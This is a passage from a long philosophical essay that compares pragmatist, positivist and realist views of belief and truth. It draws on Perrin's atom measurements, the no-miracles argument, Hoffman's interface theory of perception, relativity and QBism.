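Lewis thought the two schools differed most sharply over values. He called treating value judgements as mere expressions of emotion one of the "strangest aberrations ever to visit the mind of man". He held that they were empirical claims about what would prove good in experience, and that a fool could be mistaken about them where a wise person was not. His objection applies to Ayer, and to Carnap, who held that science could find the way to a goal but could not set the goal. As Ferrari points out, however, Schlick treated ethics as a factual science,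 and he thought people verify a statement about value by having a definite experience, a feeling of pleasure.

Historians disagree about how much still divided Lewis from the positivists. Ferrari thinks that Lewis and Schlick came close to agreeing on verification, although they started from very different positions. Peter Olen argued in 2017 that this apparent agreement hides different ideas of what philosophy is for, because Lewis wanted to keep metaphysical and moral questions that the positivists had set aside. Ferrari replies that Olen fails to distinguish Schlick from Carnap, and that Lewis criticized Carnap most harshly.

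Ferrari seems to be right about beliefs concerning watches, moons and frozen lakes, since it is hard to find one whose content Lewis and Schlick would have described differently. But they disagreed about other minds. Lewis addressed his objection on that subject to Schlick personally, and Schlick answered that the idea of being shut inside one's own experience is meaningless, which was the kind of answer Lewis had complained about. They also disagreed about ethics, and here Olen has the better case. In 1933 Lewis complained to Feigl that the Circle's theory would make ethics a branch of sociology or behaviouristic psychology, and Misak thinks he was referring to Schlick's book. Lewis wanted to know what is right as well as what people enjoy or approve of.

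### Morris's synthesis

At a Paris congress on the unity of science in September 1935, the Chicago philosopher Charles Morris proposed a programme that would give each school a part in the theory of meaning. Mormann's *Morris' Pariser Programm einer wissenschaftlichen Philosophie* describes and partly defends it. Morris took from Peirce the idea that a sign has relations to other signs, to objects and to its users. He thought logicians had concentrated on the relations among signs, traditional empiricists on those between signs and objects, and pragmatists on those between signs and users, and that a complete theory of meaning needed all three.

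"The ice will hold" has all these relations. It entails that the ice will hold a dog, it is about the lake, and skaters use it to decide whether to go out. Morris's scheme is a useful reminder that describing one of these relations does not refute a colleague who describes another. But it leaves the original question open, because it does not specify which relation the others depend on. Realists and pragmatists can both accept the scheme. A realist will say that skaters can use the sentence as they do because it describes the lake, and a pragmatist will say that it describes the lake because of how people use it.

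Morris also wanted a scientific philosophy that would start with Carnap's logic of science, move through Peirce's clarification of meaning to Dewey's study of values, and end with a general picture of the world like A. N. Whitehead's. He admitted that it would become less exact as it progressed. Carnap, by contrast, told the same congress that philosophers should purify the theory of knowledge until only the logic of science remained. He gave Morris's project lukewarm support at best for the next thirty years. According to Mormann, the two schools never overcame their difference about values.

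### A ball dropped from a roof

Lewis and Schlick both wrote as though each belief came with its own set of verifying experiences. Most beliefs do not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines someone on a roof who drops a bowling ball next to a clock with a ticking second hand. On which tick will they hear the crash? They believe that the building is about 120 metres high and that falling things accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. A ball that starts from rest falls a height *h* in the time

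t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.9 seconds

so they should expect the crash at about the fifth tick. The height alone implies nothing about the clock, and neither does the acceleration. The prediction also relies on the formula, and on many things the person has probably never considered. They assume that the clock keeps time, that air hardly slows the ball, that sound takes only about a third of a second to reach the roof, and that there is no balcony in the way.

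Now suppose that the crash comes at the seventh tick. The building might be 240 metres high, gravity might be half as strong as everyone thought, the clock might be running fast, or the ball might have bounced off an awning. Something the person believed was false, but the late crash does not show which belief. Nobody would revise their belief about gravity, because they have so much other evidence for it, but that reason for preferring a different correction does not come from the crash.

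This is why Ayer had to allow other premises in his criterion, which would otherwise exclude statements about the height of the building. But Church showed that, with those premises allowed, the criterion excluded almost nothing.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made the general argument for physics in 1906. If light consists of particles of the kind Newton described, it should travel faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and many physicists concluded that light is not made of particles. Duhem objected that Foucault had tested a group of assumptions, including some about how water attracts the particles, and that a determined defender could have kept the particles and changed another assumption. Physicists have to use good sense to decide when such a defence has become unreasonable. Einstein had brought back particles of light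 in 1905, though not Newton's kind.

In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Lewis's former student W. V. Quine extended the argument to all beliefs. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the web, the person has to change something, but they can keep any particular belief if they are willing to change enough of the others, including the laws of logic.

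If a statement's meaning consists of the observations that would verify it, and no single statement has such observations of its own, then no single statement has a meaning of its own. Quine accepted something close to this and held that the unit of empirical meaning is the whole of science. This gives pragmatists little advantage, because a single belief does not lead to any particular action by itself either.

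A less drastic response could be to identify the content of the belief with what it adds to all the predictions we make with it, as success semantics does with actions. The height also implies how long the building's shadow will be, given a belief about the angle of the sun, and whether a rope will reach the ground, given a belief about the rope's length. But what the belief adds depends on the believer's other beliefs. A person who thinks that heavy balls fall faster than light ones will draw a different conclusion from the same 120 metres, though we would still say that they agree with us about the height. This suggests that two people can share a belief if it contributes in mostly the same way to their predictions, and that there may be no exact point at which they stop sharing it.

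### Inside and outside a framework

Carnap accepted that scientists test hypotheses in groups, but he wanted to keep a distinction that Quine rejected. In "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" (1950), he argued that talking about a kind of thing requires a linguistic framework, a set of rules for making and testing statements about it. He called questions asked within a framework internal questions. For example, people with a framework for physical objects can look to see whether there is a sheet of paper on the desk, and people with a framework for numbers can calculate whether there is a prime number above a hundred.

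A philosopher who asks whether physical objects or numbers really exist, apart from any framework, is asking an external question. Carnap thought that it had no true or false answer, because the rules of evidence belong to the framework and the question is asked outside it. People can sensibly ask instead whether to adopt the framework, which they decide on practical grounds, by whether it is "expedient, fruitful" and suited to their purpose. The convenience of talking about physical objects is a reason to keep doing so, but Carnap denied that it is evidence that physical objects are real.

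This looks like a fair settlement between the traditions. We use observation to decide what to believe within a framework, and usefulness to decide which framework to have. But this works only if we can tell the rules of a framework from the claims people make within it. Quine denied that there was a sharp line between statements true because of the rules of a language and statements true because of the facts, and thought the difference was at best one of degree. Scientists weigh simplicity and convenience even when they revise an ordinary hypothesis, and experience can lead them to revise a rule.

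Misak argues that Quine took this picture from Lewis, who wrote in 1929 that people give up even their most basic principles when these no longer serve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Lewis nearer to Carnap. On its reading, Lewis thought that experience can make a principle inconvenient but can never show it to be false, so he kept the distinction Quine rejected, between such principles and claims that experience can refute. Lewis counted both logic and the laws that define basic concepts such as energy among these principles.

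The history of physics suggests that the line between proposing a new framework and doubting a fact within the old one is hard to find in practice. By the 1920s physicists knew that electrons leave certain radioactive nuclei with less energy than the nuclei lose. Niels Bohr was prepared to say that energy is conserved only on average. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carries the missing energy away, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it. Physicists compared Bohr's suggestion with Pauli's without first having to decide whether Bohr was proposing a new framework.

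Carnap had seen some of the difficulty. In 1934 he had written that scientists may alter any rule of the language of physics, and that the rules differ only in how hard they are to give up. But he still thought that changing a rule differs from changing one's mind about a fact. Someone who constructs a language can write down its rules and then say which kind of change they are making.

That is true of a constructed language, but the person on the shore never adopted a list of rules for the word "ice". Suppose that after a bad winter they stop counting the grey, waterlogged crust near the reeds as ice. They may have changed what they mean by the word or learned something about ice, and we may not be able to tell which from their drilling or their walking.

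## Does success show that a belief is accurate?

People who walk across a frozen lake and stay dry usually conclude that they were right about the ice, and they can check by drilling a hole. Scientists reason the same way about things they cannot check directly. When a theory about invisible things makes correct predictions, they conclude that those things exist. Some psychologists think this kind of reasoning fails even for what we see around us, because natural selection favored ancestors who survived and had offspring, whether or not they saw things correctly.

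### How physicists came to believe in atoms

Mach thought of atoms much as he thought of laws. In *The Science of Mechanics* he compared them to the auxiliary concepts that mathematicians introduce to simplify a calculation. Chemists used atoms to explain why one gram of hydrogen always combines with about eight grams of oxygen. Mach did not object to this, but he saw no reason to think that water contained anything corresponding to those atoms. This was a respectable position in 1900, and the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald shared it.

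The French physicist Jean Perrin undermined it by measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (Perrin, 1909) describes his experiments with gamboge, a yellow resin. He put tiny grains of equal size in water and counted them under a microscope at different heights. The grains are denser than water, but they did not all settle, because something kept jostling them. At 5, 35, 65 and 95 thousandths of a millimetre above the bottom, their numbers were in the proportion 100, 47, 23 and 12, roughly halving at each step up.

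Air thins out with height in the same way, although it takes more than five kilometres to halve, because its molecules are so light. If moving molecules do the jostling, a grain should behave like a gigantic molecule, and one law should cover both cases:

ln(n₁/n₂) = N × m × g × h / (R × T)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the counts at two levels a height h apart, m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Perrin could measure everything except N, Avogadro's number, so he solved for it and got about 7 × 10²³.

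There were other ways to get Avogadro's number. The blue of the sky depends on how strongly the molecules in air scatter sunlight. Radium gives off alpha particles, which turn into helium, so one can count the particles and measure the gas. In his book *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed thirteen procedures, whose results all lay between 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

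If there are no molecules, it is hard to see why measurements based on the colour of the sky should agree with those based on the helium from radium. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* compares this agreement to several witnesses telling the same story without having met. Most of the doubters came to accept atoms. *Perrin's Experiment Handed Ostwald 'Avogadro's Constant'* (2020) describes Ostwald as a positivist holdout who was persuaded by Perrin's work on the jostled grains. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had also treated atoms as a useful fiction, declared in 1912 that they were real, but Mach never publicly accepted them.

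By itself, agreement among the thirteen numbers shows only that the same constant belongs in thirteen equations, and a constant need not be a count of anything. The evidence that Avogadro's number is a count of separate things comes from the details of the experiments. For instance, electric charge turned up only in whole multiples of one small amount, and alpha particles arrived one at a time. Perrin's results also revealed little about what atoms are like. When Ernest Rutherford concluded in 1911 that atoms are mostly empty space, Avogadro's number did not change.

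Perrin's work posed no problem for the later positivists, who required only that some possible observation bear on a statement. Perrin had supplied many such observations. His work does count against Mach's stricter view that a theory which predicts well is just a convenient summary.

### The miracle argument and its arithmetic

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam turned this kind of reasoning into a general argument. He wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". According to this "no-miracles argument", we should expect scientists' predictions to work if electrons, genes and molecules exist and behave roughly as scientists think. Otherwise, the success of those predictions would be an enormous coincidence. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (2023) notes that Putnam credited the argument to Richard Boyd, and that J. J.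 C. Smart and Grover Maxwell had published early versions in the 1960s.

Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the argument overlooks how rare true theories may be. Suppose that 1 theory in 1,000 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5 per cent of false theories succeed by luck. Among 1,000 theories there will then be 1 true success and about 50 false ones. The chance that a successful theory is true is

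1 / (1 + 0.05 × 999) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent, although a false theory succeeds only one time in twenty. Doctors make the same mistake when they trust a fairly reliable test for a very rare disease. It is called the base-rate fallacy, the base rate here being the share of all theories that are true.

Michael Devitt replied in *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) that realists claim truth only for well-established theories, not for every theory that has had some success. If 1 in 10 of the theories under discussion is true, the same calculation gives a successful theory about a 69 per cent chance of being true. But someone who doubts realism will ask how we know that the proportion is 1 in 10. Dyck thinks the argument is unlikely to work by probability alone.

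Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, offer a way to estimate the base rate of true theories. They distinguish arguments based on one theory's success from arguments that also use the track record of its whole field. Suppose that half of the theories physicists seriously test in some field succeed, and that true theories always succeed. If only 5 per cent of false theories succeed, about 47 per cent of the tested theories must be true, and a successful theory is true with a probability of about 95 per cent. But if half of false theories succeed, the same record is consistent with a field that has no true theories.

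Perrin's case is easier, because he had many successes for one hypothesis. If we start again from a probability of 1 in 1,000, two independent successes, each of which a false theory would achieve 5 per cent of the time, raise the probability that the theory is true to 29 per cent. Three raise it to 89 per cent, and thirteen would leave hardly any doubt. This assumes that the successes are independent, so that a false theory which passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. The calculation relies on the evidence about molecules and needs no claim about science in general. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) call arguments like this one, about particular theories, "retail", and expect more from them than from "wholesale" arguments about all successful theories.

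### Theories that succeeded and were false

All these calculations assume that false theories seldom succeed. Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) uses the history of science to attack this assumption. His list of once-successful theories includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, phlogiston, caloric (the supposed fluid of heat), the vital force in physiology and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He said he could extend the list *ad nauseam*. He also argued that a theory can be about real things and still fail. His example was early atomic theory in chemistry (Lu, *Handout of Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism"*).

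The list is not a random sample, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of successful theories are false. Some of the theories on it were also not very successful. For example, physicians who bled their patients to balance the humours had little success. Realists therefore usually count a theory as successful only if it predicts something new and surprising.

Even so, some of Laudan's cases remain. In 1818 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, which he considered absurd. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. But Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic medium filling all of space, and there is no such medium.

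The caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid, also had successes. Newton's formula for the speed of sound gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C, but the measured speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who accepted the caloric theory, explained the gap. Sound compresses air so quickly that the heat this produces has no time to escape, and warm air springs back harder. Realists answer that the calculation needs only the claim that the heat does not escape, which is true, and does not depend on heat being a fluid. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) describes this as one of the most prominent realist strategies, which is to find the parts of a false theory that produced its success and show that they were at least roughly true.

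This works well for Laplace, but we know which parts to keep only because we can compare them with the later theory. Maxwell, who showed that light is electromagnetic, wrote in the 1870s that there could be no doubt that the ether existed. If he could not tell which part of his own theory would be discarded, physicists today may not be able to either.

John Wor­rall proposed in 1989 that what survives is structure. Fresnel derived formulas for how much light a surface reflects. For light that falls straight down on water, whose refractive number is 1.33, they give

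((1.33 − 1) / (1.33 + 1))² ≈ 0.02

so the water reflects about 2 per cent. Maxwell's theory has no elastic medium, but it leads to the same formulas. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is and right about how its properties are related, and that we should expect the same of our own theories. This view is called structural realism. It resembles Carnap's idea that science can describe the world by its order, like a railway map without names.

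Worrall admitted that Fresnel's equations survived unusually well. More often the old equations turn out to be approximations to the new ones, as Newton's law of gravitation is to Einstein's theory. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic difficulty against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If we know only that *some* relation connects things in a certain pattern, we know almost nothing, because with enough pebbles one can always find some relation among them that has the same pattern as a railway map. So structural realists have to say which relations they mean. Worrall can do this for Fresnel by mentioning brightness and angles, which people can measure, but then he knows more than pure structure.

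### Accepting a theory without believing it

Bas van Fraassen set out a different response, constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Lyons and Vickers name this book and Laudan's paper as the two texts that framed the debate. Van Fraassen agreed with realists, against the logical positivists, that talk about electrons means just what it seems to mean. But he thought science aims only at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. In his view, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing oneself to working with it, so scientists can accept a theory about electrons while staying agnostic about whether electrons exist.

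Van Fraassen did not think that success needed Putnam's explanation. We can explain why mice run from cats without supposing that they correctly grasp that cats are their enemies, because mice that failed to run left no descendants. Similarly, scientists drop theories that fail, so the ones we have are successful. This explains why journals contain successful theories, but not why any particular theory keeps making correct predictions after scientists have selected it.

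Van Fraassen also responded to the Perrin case in 2009. He thought Perrin had made a quantity in the molecular theory measurable by many methods whose results agree, which any good empirical theory needs, and that one could welcome this without concluding that molecules exist.

Van Fraassen's distinction between accepting a theory and believing it is the part of his position that matters most to the dispute about belief. Two chemists might both use molecular theory in every experiment, explanation and plan, though one believes in molecules and the other only accepts the theory. Bain would have said that they both believe it. Ramsey's method would not distinguish them either, because a bet has to be settled by something the bettors can observe, and the chemists agree about those outcomes. Van Fraassen needs a difference between them that shows only in what they say when asked whether they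 believe the theory, and not in anything else they are ready to do. A realist can allow such a difference, but a pragmatist will find it hard to see what it is.

### Chang's pragmatist realism

The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang takes a middle position in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022). He argues that a statement is true to the extent that people can carry out coherent activities by relying on it, and that a thing is real to the extent that they can do so by relying on its existence. An activity is coherent when its actions fit together to achieve its aim, as the movements in lighting a match do. People supply the concepts but do not control what happens when they use them, so they cannot make an activity work just by wanting it to.

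Because truth in this sense comes in degrees, Chang can grant some truth to the theories on Laudan's list. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that charcoal was full of phlogiston, and that heating it with an ore turned the ore into metal by passing phlogiston to it. They made metal this way, and Chang has argued that chemists gave phlogiston up too soon. He would not say that the concept was as good as oxygen for every purpose. For instance, the theory had trouble explaining why a metal gets heavier when it burns, since burning was supposed to release phlogiston.

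This account describes past science better than a simple division into true and false theories. A realist will still ask why smelting with charcoal was a coherent activity. The usual answer is that charcoal removes oxygen from the ore, whatever the chemist thinks is happening. Chang can accept that answer as part of another, more extensive set of activities. He rejects the further idea that its success consists in matching a ready-made list of what the world contains. He agrees with the realist that nature determines what works, but he does not think that saying "it works because it is true" adds anything.

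### Perception tuned to payoff

Males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose glass is about as shiny and brown as a female's wing cases. They had relied on a trick for recognising females that worked until people started leaving bottles about. The psychologist Donald Hoffman takes this as a hint about perception in general. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash propose that human perception relies on such tricks too. They compare it to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine by hiding what goes on inside it.

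An example shows why they think natural selection would produce such an interface. An animal visits pools that hold from 1 to 6 units of water. Too little water is not worth the trip and too much is dangerous, so the benefits of the six amounts, in order, are 1, 3, 6, 6, 3 and 1. The animal's eyes can give it only two signals.

Suppose one signal means "low" (1 to 3) and the other "high" (4 to 6). The average payoff is 3.33 in both groups, so the signals are accurate about the water but don't help the animal choose a pool. Now suppose one signal stands for 3 and 4 and the other for the rest, so that the average payoffs are 6 and 2. An animal choosing between two random pools with different amounts of water will average 4.4 with this system and 3.33 with the other. Its descendants will take over, although they use the same signal for the smallest and largest amounts of water.

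Simulations by Hoffman and his collaborators gave the same result. The result depends on the payoff rising and then falling as the amount increases. If more water were always better, sorting by amount would be the same as sorting by payoff. Hoffman thinks such cases are rare, since too much or too little of most things is bad for most animals. Payoffs also depend on the organism. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* gives the example of eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala but poison a hungry person.

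### What the theorem assumes

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues go further in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* and offer a theorem. It compares two animals that have the same senses and know how likely each state of the world is and how much fitness it would yield, but choose differently. The "Truth" animal finds the single most probable state behind each signal and compares the fitness those states would yield. The "Fitness-only" animal averages the fitness from all the states that could lie behind a signal, weighted by their probabilities.

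The example has three foods. An excellent one has a payoff of 20 but makes up only 1/7 of the supply. The other two have payoffs of 4 and 3, and each makes up 3/7. The first signal most probably comes from the food worth 4, and the second from the food worth 3, so the Truth strategy chooses the first signal. But the excellent food produces the second signal more often than the first, which raises the second signal's average payoff to 6.6, against 5 for the first, so the Fitness-only strategy chooses the second signal and wins.

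Averaging can never do worse than relying on the best guess, so Truth cannot win in the long run. Prakash and colleagues also calculate that if an animal has *n* possible signals, and the probabilities and payoffs are drawn at random from all the possibilities, the chance that Truth strictly loses is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). That is 1/3 for four signals and about 98 per cent for a hundred. But real payoffs are not random draws, since a pool with slightly more water than another usually has a similar payoff.

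The names of the two strategies are misleading. Fitness-only uses everything Truth knows about the world, and then uses the less probable states as well. Think of the walker for whom crossing the ice saves 20 minutes and falling in is as bad as losing 1,980. With a credence of 0.9 that the ice will hold, the Truth strategy says that it most probably will, and sends the walker across. Averaging gives

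0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,980 = −180

and keeps the walker on the shore. The walker who stays has not given up on describing the lake, and needs a more detailed description of it than the one who falls in. The theorem is a good argument against acting on a best guess and ignoring the risks. It says little about whether perception is accurate, since both animals perceive through the same signals.

Prakash and colleagues reply that they reject the idea of inference about the objective world and granted it only for comparison. In that case, the argument that perception is inaccurate has to rest on cases like the pools, where the signals themselves differ.

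### Animals with more than one thing to do

Suppose the animal at the pools also bathes, and that more water is always better for bathing, so the six amounts are worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for that purpose. It needs to drink and to bathe equally often, and it always knows which it wants. The table shows its average gain when it chooses between two different pools.

| How the two signals divide the amounts | Drinking | Bathing | Both |
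|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 4–6 | 3.33 | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| 3–4 and all the rest | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.95 |
| 1–2 and 3–6 | 3.87 | 4.30 | 4.08 |

The system that is best for drinking is useless for bathing. The best of the three overall keeps the amounts in order but does not divide them evenly.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested this on a larger scale with Hoffman's own kind of simulation. Each perceptual system represented eleven amounts of a resource with two colours, and counted as accurate if it split the amounts at a single point, with one colour below and the other above. A thousand simulated animals made a hundred choices per generation, and those that collected more had more offspring. With one payoff rule, 92 per cent of the simulations ended with an inaccurate system dominant,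 much as Hoffman had found. With 2,000 different rules, 97 per cent ended with an accurate one, although only about 1 per cent of the possible systems were accurate to begin with. The number of goals mattered less than how different they were, and with just two goals that had very little in common, an accurate system became dominant every time.

This result assumes that an animal's goals do not change how things look to it. As support, Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions, which persist after we learn they are illusions, but they acknowledge that psychologists still argue about the general claim. If a pool looked different to a thirsty animal than to a dirty one, each goal could have its own interface.

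Martínez reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In his model, a weak smell is best when the bark is dark and a strong one when it is light, so smell alone cannot indicate whether a tree is good. The beetle does best when its sense of smell signals how strong the smell is and a later stage combines that signal with the colour. This gives the beetle an average payoff of 0.66, against 0.44 for the best interface. An interface does better only if the ideal smells for the two kinds of bark are nearly the same.

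What an animal needs to sense also depends on what it can do about its situation. Barton Anderson, as summarised in Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth*, argued that an animal which senses only that something is wrong does not know which way to correct it. The drinker that sorts pools into good and bad gives the same signal for 1 and for 6. That is enough if it can only leave, but if it could dig a channel, it would need to know whether to let water in or out.

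Hoffman and his colleagues have not accepted these conclusions. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, they replied to earlier critics that their simulations had covered every possible definition of accurate perception, and that no form of it could compete with an interface sufficiently tuned to fitness. That may be true for an animal with one payoff rule, but Berke and colleagues changed the number of payoff rules while keeping the same definition of accurate perception.

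The models behind these replies cannot show that space, time or physical objects exist as we perceive them. In every model, the programmer decides in advance that the world contains amounts of something in a certain order, and accuracy means preserving that order. In *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, Edelman (2014) concludes only that perception can be true of relations among things even if it does not resemble the things. Worrall makes a similar claim about physics.

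### Evidence that the argument needs

Hoffman concludes that organisms, food and genes are icons, like everything else we perceive. Yet biologists learned about natural selection by looking at organisms, food and genes. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that Hoffman's position defeats itself, because if it is right, we have lost our evidence for the theory of evolution, one of its premises.

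*Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories* (2024), a reply in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, says that the mathematics of a theory can overturn the concepts the theory began with. This has some merit, since a theory can help us find where it fails. Hoffman could also present his argument as a conditional: if evolution works as biologists think, then we do not see the world as it is.

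But we can accept the conditional and still doubt its premise instead of accepting its conclusion. Hoffman wants to keep an abstract form of Darwinism, in which strategies compete for payoffs, and give up the claim that the animals we perceive are real. Yet the reason for thinking that anything in reality competes for payoffs came from finches, fossils and bacteria, and it is hard to see what would support the equations without them. Bagwell's objection seems right about the claim that nothing we perceive is real. It doesn't undermine the weaker claim, illustrated by the beetles, that our senses leave out a great deal and exaggerate what matters to us.

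### When usefulness and accuracy coincide

Accuracy by itself does no harm to an animal. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) worked through every case in a world with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. A system that only tells the first two states from the last two carries one bit of information and always names the left-hand digit correctly. A system that confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other states carries 1.5 bits and is right only 75 per cent of the time. So more information can be worse if it is the wrong information. But if a system keeps all its distinctions and adds new ones, its best possible score never falls, as long as the additions use no extra resources. Usefulness and accuracy diverge when distinctions take substantial resources or are limited in number, so that the animal has to choose among them.

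Dalla Riva states which distinctions selection will then favour. The measure for any two states of the world is the squared difference between their rewards on each task, averaged over all tasks. At the pools, amounts 3 and 4 give the same reward for drinking and differ by 1 for bathing, so the average is 0.5. Amounts 1 and 6 also give the same reward for drinking but differ by 5 for bathing, so the average is 12.5. An animal short of signals therefore does better to confuse 3 with 4 than 1 with 6. If the average is zero, the difference doesn't affect the reward on any task, and selection does not favour noticing it. As tasks become more varied, fewer differences are safe to ignore. Computer scientists have proved related results about artificial agents.

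The same condition helps with scientific theories. A belief that serves one purpose may succeed for reasons that have little to do with its truth, but luck is a much less likely explanation when many people combine the belief with other information and use it for purposes its inventor never considered. Perrin's number met this condition in optics, electricity and radioactivity. The surveyor's report about the ice meets it on a smaller scale when skaters and van drivers both rely on it. Peirce had the same condition in mind when he tied meaning to conduct in every situation and for every purpose. When a belief is that useful, the pragmatist's and the realist's standards will rarely give different results.

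Positivists and pragmatists disagree most often about beliefs with a narrow use. A navigator can still find a ship's latitude by treating the stars as points on a great sphere that turns round the Earth once a day. This works because the calculation doesn't depend on how far away the stars are. Someone who wanted to send a probe to one of them would need a different belief, because the distance would matter.

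## Can a description leave the observer out?

Navigators picture the stars on a sphere that turns around the Earth because they observe the stars from the Earth. Astronomers replaced this picture with a description that isn't centred on the observer, and realists hope that every science can do the same. Dewey rejected the idea that a knower is a spectator, and would have doubted that anyone could remove the observer completely.

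People who say that knowledge depends on the observer may mean any of four things:

- Observers choose which questions to ask. The surveyor measured the thickness of the ice, and ignored its colour, because people wanted to skate.
- Observers see from a place. Someone on the jetty cannot see the ice behind the reeds.
- What observers' beliefs say depends on them. "The ice is safe" means one thing to a skater and another to a van driver.
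- What is true depends on them.

A realist can accept all of these claims except the one about truth. The question is whether that one follows from the others.

### From choosing a question to making an answer true

Choosing a question does not fix its answer. The surveyor chose to measure the ice but did not choose the reading of twelve centimetres. The choice does affect the surveyor's evidence, since drilling only beside the jetty reveals nothing about the ice near the reeds.

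The content of some beliefs depends on where the observer is. A person on the jetty believes the reeds are to the left, and a friend on the far shore believes they are to the right. Both can give the reeds' location without mentioning themselves by saying the reeds are at the western end of the water.

The American philosopher John Perry argued in 1979 that some beliefs are hard to treat this way. Suppose a skater has a perfect map of the ice and everyone on it. The skater sees that someone in a red coat is heading for the thin patch, but does not realise who it is. More detail about the person in the red coat may not help. The skater will stop only after thinking "that's me". Pragmatists can fairly cite this example, because the missing belief changes what the skater does. But "I am heading for thin ice" is true because of where the skater is going and how thick the ice is there, whatever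 the skater thinks.

Curiel (2020) argues in *Schematizing the Observer and the Epistemic Content of Theories* that even the content of a physical theory depends on observers. Physicists describe the water in a glass with equations that treat it as a continuous fluid. The equations break down at small enough scales. The length at which they do so varies with the fluid and the conditions, and it changes as physicists improve their instruments and their models of those instruments. Curiel concludes that we can't say which systems a theory is about without including the people who measure them and the accuracy they can achieve.

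This is a good argument about content, but it does not show that truth depends on the observer. Once physicists have said how large an error they will tolerate, the water determines whether the equations stay within it. The stronger claim about truth would require a case in which the facts are still incomplete after we have settled what the question means, and physics seems to offer two.

### Three clocks and one rule

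Two beacons float in space 900,000 kilometres apart, a distance that light covers in three seconds. A spaceship passes one beacon and then the other at 60 per cent of the speed of light. By the beacons' clocks, the trip takes five seconds. By the ship's clock, it takes four. Both beacons pass the same window of the ship, so for the crew the two events, passing the first beacon and passing the second, happen in the same place. The crew of another ship, going the opposite way at the same speed, will get a third pair of figures for the time and distance between the same two events.

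| Observer | Time between the events (seconds) | Distance between them (light-seconds) | Time² − distance² |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest beside the beacons | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| On the ship | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| On the ship going the other way | 8.5 | 7.5 | 16 |

None of the observers has made a mistake, because in Einstein's theory of relativity the time between two events depends on how the observer is moving. The rule connecting their figures is the same for all of them. Anyone who knows the ships' speeds can use it to work out what the other clocks will show, and everyone who subtracts the squares gets 16.

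So "five seconds passed" is incomplete in the same way as "the reeds are on the left." It leaves out the observer's motion, which has nothing to do with what the observer believes or wants. A clock bolted to the ship will show four seconds even if the ship is empty. Physicists can also describe the events without referring to any particular observer, by using the quantity that is the same for all observers.

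### A quantum state as somebody's credences

Physicists disagree about whether there is a shared description of this kind in quantum theory. Their simplest example is spin, a property of particles such as electrons. A physicist can measure it along any direction and always gets one of two results, "up" or "down". Physicists summarise what they expect from such measurements in a *quantum state*, and calculate probabilities from it using a rule Max Born proposed in 1926. Textbooks usually treat the state as a property of the particle.

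The physicists Christopher Fuchs, Rüdiger Schack and David Mermin hold that a particle's quantum state belongs to the person who uses it. On their view, called QBism (originally short for Quantum Bayesianism), the state is a set of credences, much as Ramsey understood them, about what that person will experience if they act on the particle. Fuchs and Stacey (2025) write in *QBism, Polishing Some Points* that if the person vanished, the state would too. Two people can assign different states to one particle without either being wrong. The result of a measurement is also personal, since it is an experience of whoever made the measurement.

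QBists deny more firmly than most that believing something makes it true. *QBism and the Greeks* (2014) counts even a probability of 1 as a degree of belief. Fuchs and Stacey compare it to being completely sure that a partner will never cheat, even though the partner still may.

For a QBist, the Born rule is a test of whether someone's credences fit together. Count "up" as +1 and "down" as −1, and suppose that a physicist expects an average of 0.6 along one direction, 0.8 along a second at right angles to it, and 0 along a third at right angles to both. The rule then fixes what to expect halfway between the first two:

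(0.6 + 0.8) / √2 ≈ 0.99

which means that "up" is almost certain. A physicist who finds this absurd should change something, but the rule does not specify which of the four numbers to change.

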